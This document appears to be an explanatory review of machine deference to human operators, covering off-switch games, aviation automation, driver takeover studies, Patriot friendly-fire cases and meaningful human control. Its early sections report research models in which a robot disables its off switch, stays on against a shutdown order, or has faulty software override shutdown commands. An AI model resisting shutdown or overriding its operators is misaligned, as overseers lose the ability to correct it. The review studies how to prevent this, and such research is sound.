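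*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, because normally distributed beliefs and Boltzmann-distributed errors are not very realistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people reason imperfectly, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable the off switch.

A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but worse at choosing which action to propose, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the loss in decision quality grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

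### Repeated decisions and private information

The original game has only one round, and the human's answer is free. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* relaxes these assumptions. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a machine learns a person's objective by interacting with them. A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off.)

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot can infer that the action was bad, but the other action might be useful in the remaining 99 rounds. Its best policy is therefore to skip the bad action and stay on, against the human's instruction. The problem goes away if the human can also answer "wait", meaning "don't do that, but stay on", because the robot can then take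 "off" to mean that the human wants it to shut down. A drone with separate controls for cancelling a descent and ending the flight would give its operator the same choice.

Another difficulty arises when the person and the machine each know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

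| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve only on the new system, which averages (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 point. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Sometimes acting without asking is better, even though the person reasons perfectly, because the person can't tell which kind of code is about to run.

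This changes if the assistant can report the type of code, because the person can then approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can communicate everything it observes, the other can safely make every decision. A drone that sends its thermal image to the operator therefore has less reason to act alone. Partial communication is less dependable, and in some of their examples it makes the best policy defer less.

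### Obedience and wrong models

Milli and colleagues studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a person and decides whether to follow each one. The robot and the person share an objective, but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about the objective from the orders, though the person sometimes gives a bad one. Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns, on average, compared with following every order.

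If its model of the person is correct, the best possible robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it does better unless the person always gives the best order. It can do better because many orders together reveal more about the objective than any single order. Less reliable people leave more room for improvement, although the robot takes longer to learn from them. In the long run, the robot follows an order only when it is the best one.

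A robot that sometimes overrides orders can lose its advantage over an obedient one if its model of what the person cares about is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out things the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary, but eventually gained the full advantage.

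The search drone would obey too little if its model left out power lines, because it would treat the operator's detours as mistakes. Milli and colleagues propose a test for gaps of this kind:

1. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever they are.
2. For each order, the software finds the preferences that best explain it, taken alone, and works out which action they would recommend.
3. If the recommended action nearly always matches the order, the robot starts using its own judgement. If not, the model is probably missing something, so the robot goes on obeying.

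In the simulations, this test improved results when the model was incomplete and did no lasting harm when the model was complete. But the simulated people made only Boltzmann mistakes, and each decision was independent of the last. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows why learning from orders can't replace a working off switch. In its example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the machine's objective, so that it counts a loss of 50 points as a gain. The loss occurs in half of these cases. This lowers the average by 2.5 points, more than the machine's useful work can make up. A shutdown command doesn't help if the software decides whether to follow it, because the faulty software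 is certain that continuing is better.

If engineers hard-code the machine to obey the command, the average becomes 0.9. But this works only if the machine can't avoid situations where people can switch it off. Carey argues, more practically, that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, not on the correctness of everything the machine has learned. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly proposes separate objectives in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

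### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The machine shouldn't wait for the operator when the operator is unconscious and the aircraft is seconds from the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) handles this situation on F-16 fighters. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict a crash. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. The pilot doesn't have to act, but can override it.

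Edwards Air Force Base describes a trainee who survived because the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) activated after he lost consciousness under g-force. Futurism's *An Autopilot System on an F-16 Saved an Unconscious Fighter Pilot* reports a case in which a trainee passed out at 8.3g and the aircraft fell about 4,300 feet in less than 20 seconds before the system recovered it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. That count does not include false activations, which are also needed to judge the system.

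*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes an automatic system to keep small civilian aircraft from hitting the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the report but did not adopt it as policy. The report sets out three principles: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Not interfering matters because pilots often ignore or disable safety systems that activate unnecessarily. The system therefore has to wait as long as it can while still leaving room to recover. It warns the pilot, steers away from the ground and stops when the danger has passed. The pilot must also be able to disconnect it and take manual control immediately.

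Activating late gives the machine stronger grounds for overriding the pilot. A capable pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the lack of response is evidence that the pilot is unable to act or unaware of the danger. The machine's prediction of a crash is also less likely to be wrong than it was ten seconds earlier.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) seemed too high. Albright (2019) explains in *Case Study Lion Air 610* that Boeing added MCAS because larger engines made the aircraft unstable in some rare conditions. On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Another 157 died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following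 March.

The Lion Air aircraft was nearly lost the day before it crashed. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), one sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS, so the crew didn't understand what was happening. A third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit helped them.

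Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash criticised the design of MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and activated repeatedly (AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The investigators found that the assumptions about how crews would respond were wrong. They named no single cause, and also blamed the sensor's misalignment, gaps in pilot reporting and training, and weak oversight of the aircraft's certification (Bellamy, 2019).

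Both systems could take control without asking, but they differed in several ways.

| Design feature | Auto GCAS | MCAS on Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A predicted crash, at the last moment | A high angle-of-attack reading |
| Evidence | Position, aircraft performance and terrain map | One sensor |
| Movement | Away from the ground | Nose down |
| How the pilot could stop it | A dedicated override | Recognise the problem and treat it as a trim fault |

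The direction in which a false activation moves the aircraft determines how much harm it is likely to do. An unnecessary climb usually just interrupts the flight, although LeClair and colleagues warn that it could occasionally create a new risk of collision. An unnecessary dive soon after take-off leaves the crew very little time to recover.

MCAS also responded too little to the pilots' resistance. When a crew keeps correcting the same automatic movement, either the crew or the sensor is wrong, and software that reads only one sensor has little basis for determining which. It could at least have stopped after the first few corrections and left the pilots to fly.

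The comparison has limits because it sets one system's successes against another's worst failures. An unconscious pilot is also not disagreeing with the machine. The rescues show that Auto GCAS can act when nobody else will, but not that a machine should overrule an alert pilot who insists, and the override lets that pilot keep control.

### Why defer to an operator who is probably wrong?

Suppose the drone picks the right area 90% of the time and the operator 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the drone is:

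(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

When the two disagree, the drone should still be right more often than the operator, but by a much smaller margin than its 90% record suggests. If its accuracy in today's weather is only 75%, the probability that it is right falls to 0.43, and the operator is more likely to be right. A moderate error in the drone's estimate of its own accuracy is therefore enough to reverse the decision about whether it should defer, and this error matters most when it disagrees with the operator.

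Whether the machine should defer can also depend on who has the authority to decide. Suppose a child is missing on the ridge and two adults are missing in the valley. The drone can estimate the chance of finding each of them, but those estimates don't settle who should come first. The rescue service has given the operator the authority to make that decision. This argument for deference applies only to the authorised operator, not to anyone else who picks up the controller.

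Accountability is another reason for the machine to defer. An operator can explain a decision to search the ridge, but can't reasonably answer for a drone that ignored the order and went somewhere else. Deference also makes the drone easier to work with, because the operator can plan without having to guess when it will refuse an order.

### Narrow overrides agreed in advance

These arguments apply less well when the operator can't give an order, or when an obvious slip would cause irreversible harm. For such cases, the rescue service can agree with the operator on a few overrides before the flight. For example, the operator might accept a rule that the drone will not descend within 20 metres of a mapped power line. If the operator orders such a descent at the end of a long shift, the drone hovers and reports the line. It is then following a decision the operator made earlier, when rested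 and in no hurry.

The operator may have information the drone lacks, such as that engineers took the line down last week, so a deliberate second command should cancel the refusal. The drone should also need stronger evidence to start its own manoeuvre than to decline an order, because hovering after a refusal usually leaves the operator's other options open.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly proposes that humans make decisions at defined points in a software agent's work, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Operators can relax the approval requirements as the agent proves reliable. This resembles the test in which Milli and colleagues' robot has to obey ten orders before using its own judgement. However, a good record on routine tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will handle rare emergencies.

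Critics of machine overrides can point out that MCAS was supposed to act only in rare conditions, but a false reading triggered it during an ordinary flight. Besides limiting when an override should act, designers therefore have to check the trigger against independent evidence, limit how far and how often the machine can act, and tell operators that the override exists. Even then, a cancel command helps only operators who can work out what is happening and use it in time.

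## Can the operator take back control in time?

An operator who has spent ten minutes watching a search drone fly itself may not know how hard the wind is pushing it or which gullies still need checking, even with the same video on screen as someone flying by hand. If the drone suddenly hands over control, that operator has to work out what is going on before acting. Someone who had been flying it by hand would already know both things and could act at once.

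### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Suppose the drone's battery reads 30%. The operator also needs to realise that the wind is draining it faster than planned, and that the drone won't get home from the ridge unless it turns back within four minutes. A display can show the 30%, but the operator has to work out the rest, partly from memory of the flight so far.

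People who control a process by hand learn what it is doing as they work. Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that manual operators in industrial plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

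Operators who only watch a system struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps more, but someone still has to notice if it fails.

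Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. As the wind strengthens, the drone tilts further into it and holds its position, until it reaches its maximum tilt and starts to drift. The operator sees a steady picture until the drone needs help. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor what they control for unusual changes.

### The ironies of automation

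Bainbridge's main argument is that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These are usually the hardest tasks, and the operator now has less practice for them. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator who takes over because something has gone wrong may perform like a beginner.

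Better automation makes this worse because the operator gets less practice. Suppose an operator supervises the drone for 500 hours a year, and it needs three minutes of manual flying once every 50 hours. The operator then takes over ten times a year and gets 30 minutes of practice. If engineers make the drone ten times more reliable, the operator takes over once a year and gets three minutes. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

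Training also has limits. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so operators have to learn general strategies as well as specific responses. She also worried that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience.

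*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on process control and aviation rather than an experiment, but the argument has lasted well. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends it to the specialists who design training and procedures for operators. These specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it. For example, a search procedure that omits quarries works only if the operator is willing to depart from it when the walker might be in one.

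### Handover experiments in automated cars

Automated driving provides the most measurements of how quickly people take back control. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may read or watch a film, but has to take over when the car requests it. The time budget is the time between this request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a simulator while the car drives itself. An alert sounds as the car approaches, say, two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, and the researchers measure how long the person takes to steer or brake.

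*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, almost all in simulators. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or looking at another task, and when the alert used sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. This supports Bainbridge's point about practice, but experiments with repeated takeovers may therefore underestimate how long a driver who faces one only once a year would take.

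*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control across the 520 results in that meta-analysis. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers probably didn't hurry.

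A quick response doesn't prove that the driver understands the situation. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as ending with the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect when the steering angle or brake pedal passes a small threshold. But a startled driver who swerves by reflex would pass the same threshold. The time drivers take to put their hands back on the wheel is an even weaker sign of understanding, since two studies in the review found that it hardly changes between scenarios.

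In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues summarise, the first response took up little of the handover. The cars travelled at 60 kilometres per hour. The last column is the time budget minus the average response time.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.07 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 2.98 seconds | 4.02 seconds |
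| 11 seconds | 3.47 seconds | 7.53 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 3.08 seconds | 11.92 seconds |

Takeover time levelled off at just over 3 seconds, but the recommended budget was 15 seconds. Drivers apparently needed most of the extra time after their first movement. Gold and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2013, when they tested budgets of 5 and 7 seconds at 120 kilometres per hour. Drivers took over after an average of 2.10 and 2.89 seconds respectively, but their situation awareness was still low with the 7-second budget. In 2.89 seconds, the car travelled about 96 metres.

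The quality of control after a handover is harder to compare, because researchers have used at least 38 different measures. Some count a long minimum time to collision as a good result, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. Liang and colleagues' review nevertheless shows that drivers with short time budgets generally take over quickly but poorly, while longer budgets lead to steadier driving and fewer accidents, up to a point. In one experiment with between 3 and 6 seconds left after the driver took over, 4 seconds was the shortest time that kept collisions below the researchers' limit. Drivers may also treat very early takeover requests as false alarms.

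Average takeover times hide the drivers who are most at risk. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take back control, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver two standard deviations slower would need about 8 seconds, more than the 7-second budget that many studies use. The situation was not urgent, so some of these drivers may not have hurried. Martens and Zhang (2020) make the same point about their own meta-analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. They note that collisions come from the outliers, whereas their analysis used average times and did not measure the quality of takeovers.

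In 1,143 takeovers on real roads reported by four manufacturers, drivers took control in 1.14 seconds on average. These drivers were testing the cars for the manufacturers and were probably watching the road, so the average may be too low for a driver who is absorbed in a film and has lost awareness of the road.

Liang and colleagues calculate that the time budgets recommended in ten experiments leave an average of 6 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This average is a useful rough guide, but it depends heavily on which budgets the researchers chose to test, because in eight of the ten experiments the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. The review favours an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long the driver will need and adds a buffer. That would work well for the end of a motorway, which the car can anticipate minutes ahead, but the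 car can't give 15 seconds' notice of an obstacle it detects 5 seconds away.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

If one person supervises several drones, each handover also competes with the others for attention. Robotics researchers estimate the largest manageable number with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it ready to work alone again. Fan-out is the number of drones one operator can manage. With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15, fan-out is 60 / 15 + 1 = 5. After spending 15 seconds on the first drone, the operator has 60 seconds to spend 15 on each of four others before the first needs attention again.

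Changing objectives shorten neglect time, because a drone's instructions go out of date sooner. If neglect time halves to 30 seconds, fan-out falls to 30 / 15 + 1 = 3. An operator who still has five drones will take 75 seconds to attend to them all, so each drone works for 30 seconds after its turn and then waits another 30 for the operator.

The formula makes supervision look easier than it is, for at least three reasons.

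- Waiting: drones don't request help at even intervals. Two that need attention together force one to wait, even if the operator has enough time on average.
- Lost awareness: the operator has to remember what each drone was doing. If this takes 10 seconds per switch, interaction time rises from 15 to 25 seconds, and fan-out falls from 5 to 3 with the original neglect time.
- Simultaneous alarms: fog can affect all five drones at once. If each can hover safely for 40 seconds, the operator will reach the fourth after 45 seconds and the fifth after 60, which is too late for both.

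A new objective has much the same effect as the fog. If a ranger's report means all five drones should go to the valley and the operator has to redirect them one by one, the fifth will follow its old plan for another 60 seconds, flying 600 metres at 10 metres per second. A single command to the whole group would avoid most of this delay.

### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

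The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They sent the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply.

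Both pieces of information were weaker evidence than they seemed. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew depended on a radio relay through another battery nearby and had poor information about the surrounding airspace.

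The crew could fire or wait, and they fired. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew, and nothing on their display showed whether it was one. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that they had followed the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among the causes.

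The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. According to Central Command's summary of the investigation, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But agreement between batteries adds little if they share the same software and source of error, just as repeated nudges over a slow video link are only one piece of evidence.

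*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, gives a different account of that order. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley writes that radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation. The batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the order caused a launcher to fire. Hawley's personal account conflicts with the official summary, in which the command centre ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but that the summary gave no details. If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because the officer did not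 realise what the command would do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles, since eight of nine engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But the board criticised Patriot's largely automatic protocol, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period.

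Trusting the system was a mistake even though it was rarely wrong about any one flight. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in about 1 sortie in 20,000, but of the 11 targets it engaged, nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needed to know that about 18% of the targets engaged were friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control, better identification equipment and a better shared picture of the airspace.

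Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice. He quotes a general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By 2017, the Army had added false alarms to its training but had not made the training much longer, and similar errors still occurred in tests.

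Even with minutes to act, an operator may still not veto an engagement in time. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 22 December 2024, while the cruiser's strike group was under attack in the Red Sea. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Confusion during the attack may explain the delay better than automation does.

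### Volume and tempo in Ukraine

Operators in Ukraine may face thousands of decisions a week, far more than the handful the Patriot crews made in a month. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief claims that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera images. People still check the targets and decide whether to attack. The article warns that tired analysts could "rubber-stamp" what the software proposes, a form of automation bias, but gives no measurements of how often this happens. The 12,000 figure also needs independent confirmation.

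If the figure is right, it amounts to one target every 50 seconds, day and night. That is far too many for one person, but not necessarily for a team. If checking a target takes two minutes, checking 12,000 takes 400 hours, which ten people could do in a 40-hour week. At ten minutes per target, the same work needs 50 people. Whether a team can keep up therefore depends as much on the number of analysts and the care each target needs as on the total number of targets.

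Speed is a harder limit, because hiring more analysts won't make any of them react faster. The same article describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming drones without human approval for each one. It argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than letting the interceptor act within preset limits. This is plausible when the targets are uncrewed and the area is clear of friendly aircraft. But the Patriot software's worst errors were also in identifying targets, so the argument depends on how reliably the interceptor distinguishes drones from crewed aircraft.

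### What is a veto worth?

The drone's descent through the trees gives a way to put a number on this. Acting alone was worth 2 points on average, and deferring to an operator who is right with probability q was worth 10q − 4. Now suppose the drone will descend unless the operator vetoes it, and the operator reaches a decision in time with probability t. Then:

gain from the veto = t × (10q − 6)

| Situation | t | q | Gain |
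|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time, information and practice | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Too late three times out of four | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Too little information to improve on the drone | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Out of practice and guessing | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Because the formula multiplies time by judgement, plenty of one can't make up for having none of the other. An operator who always lets the drone go ahead also adds nothing, however much time there is. An operator who guesses can do harm, by vetoing good descents as well as bad ones. The Patriot crew had a minute, which might have been enough if they'd had a better picture of the airspace and practice at spotting false alarms.

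Bainbridge advises designers to provide a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If they can't, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the system. The search drone seldom needs such measures because it can usually slow down. Slowing a 40-metre descent from 5 metres per second to 1 increases the time the operator has to veto it from 8 seconds to 40 seconds.

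## What does meaningful human control require?

Slowing the drone's descent gives the operator 40 seconds to veto it, but control requires more than time to veto. The operator may not know why the drone is descending, and the drone's software may be unable to take the operator's reason for objecting into account. Philosophers, armed forces and lawmakers have tried to define what else control requires. They disagree most about whether a person must be able to intervene while the machine is acting, or whether good decisions beforehand can be enough.

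### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give an influential philosophical answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They derive two conditions for machines from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own.

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
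- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking concerns human reasons, which cover more situations than commands do. Suppose the operator tells the drone to avoid the power lines on its map, because a collision could drop a live cable on somebody. If the drone's camera detects an unmapped cable and the drone keeps flying towards it, the drone has obeyed the command but failed to track the reason. If it turns away while the operator is on the phone, it has tracked the reason even though the operator gave no command at that moment.

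Engineers can check for tracking by changing a reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For example, they could simulate the same search twice, once with a group of children under the flight path and once without. If the drone takes the same path both times, its behaviour does not track the children's safety.

Tracing can fail even when a person makes the final decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado chose to fire, but their training had not taught them how easily the software could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, so they do not seem to meet the first half of the tracing condition. The people who set the classification criteria or designed the training might meet it.

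Tracking does not settle whose reasons should count most when those of the operator, the rescue service and the walker's family conflict. Tracing looks too easy to satisfy. A company could send one manager on a course and have them sign a statement accepting responsibility, without changing how the machine works.

### Four design properties

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2023) turns this philosophy into four properties engineers can aim for, and illustrates them with automated cars and hiring software. The table applies the four properties to the search drone.

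| Property | A test for the search drone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The designers state which morally significant situations the system may operate in, and it stays within them | The rescue service allows searches of open hillside, but no descents over people or within 20 metres of a mapped power line | Partial, because the map may omit a line and nobody considered quarries |
| People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | The operator has switched to the valley, but the drone's belief in the ridge is still 0.999 | Fails until the software detects the change |
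| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | The operator answers for descents that they can veto | Passes with one slow drone, but fails if five need attention at once |
| Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who know they are responsible | A log ties each descent to the operator who approved it, or to the manager who authorised automatic descents | Passes only if those people knew their role beforehand |

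The first property extends an idea from automated driving, where an operational design domain is the set of conditions a car can handle, such as motorways in dry weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to the technical ones. The drone may be able to hover over a campsite, but the rescue service could rule this out because the drone would film people in their tents.

Pictures can be compatible without being identical. The operator needs to know that the detection software performs worse on a hot afternoon, but not how it processes an image. Similarly, the drone doesn't need all the information from the walker's family, as long as the operator can tell it which area to search.

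Matching responsibility to ability addresses the case of the manager who signs a statement but can't change anything. It would also count against Boeing's introduction of MCAS on the 737 MAX, since the company relied on pilots to recover from a system it had not told them about. Designers can restore the match by giving the operator more control or assigning the responsibility to someone else. If one operator can't supervise five drones, the manager who assigned all five should answer for the descents nobody had time to check.

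None of the properties has a threshold, so two engineers could look at the same drone and disagree about whether its representation of the task is compatible enough with the operator's.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US military policy uses a more flexible standard. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Under the directive, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

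The case for flexibility is that the right amount of human involvement depends on the situation. Suppose ten missiles will reach a ship in 20 seconds. If the crew had to approve every interception, they would have two seconds for each, which is too short for a real decision. Human judgement can do more good earlier, when the commander decides whether to switch on the automatic defences and checks for friendly aircraft. A flexible policy could demand much more of officers who have several days to plan an attack on a building.

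The directive's weakness is the word "appropriate", because the department that wants to use a weapon also decides how much judgement is appropriate for it. As threats get faster, that amount can shrink without anyone changing the text.

Recent US documents suggest that human control may be shrinking. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the operator from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also raises the possibility that the speed of future warfare will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational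 decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing only current systems, but the assurance would then reveal little about future ones.

The directive is also due to change. In June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, a presidential memorandum from early that month gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a revised directive, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide to US policy.

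### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that "control" is the wrong goal for military machines. In their view, it assumes machines with little autonomy and operators who micromanage them. They draw on mission command, an approach to leadership with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and leaves them to decide how. The commander has four functions:

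1. establishing the intent, meaning the purpose of the operation and the result it should produce
2. determining roles, responsibilities and relationships
3. setting rules and constraints
4. monitoring the situation and progress.

For the search drone, the intent might be to find the walker before dark. The constraints might be to stay 20 metres from power lines, not to descend over people, and to return when the battery reaches 30%. The drone then picks its own route. If it flies behind the ridge and loses its radio link, live control is impossible, but the orders still apply. This approach also relies less on sudden handovers, because commanders can think before the flight, when they have time and good information.

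Responsibility is also fairly clear in this model. Hepworth and colleagues cite Australian military doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. Control is narrower and covers authority over part of what subordinates do to carry out orders. A commander who delegates a search to a drone is therefore still accountable for the search.

Mission command is difficult to apply to machines because it was designed for people. A human searcher told to find the walker before dark would probably look in a quarry that nobody had mentioned, because they understand the purpose of the order. The drone would do so only if its software could work out from the purpose that quarries matter. A human subordinate can also refuse an unlawful order, and can be punished for obeying one. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They assess whether machines can satisfy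 each principle of mission command, and for several principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on the machine's capabilities and role.

Their criticism of meaningful human control applies to a rule that a person must approve or steer every action. It is much weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, whose tracking condition allows a machine to act alone if it responds to the right reasons. A commander's intent is one way to give the machine those reasons, so meaningful human command looks more like a method of satisfying the tracking condition than an alternative to it.

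### Humans as handlers

Mountain rescue teams already work with partners whose reasoning they can't inspect. A search dog's handler can't smell what the dog smells, but learns from long practice how the dog behaves when it has found a scent and when it is tired. The handler decides when to let the dog off the lead and is accountable if it bites someone.

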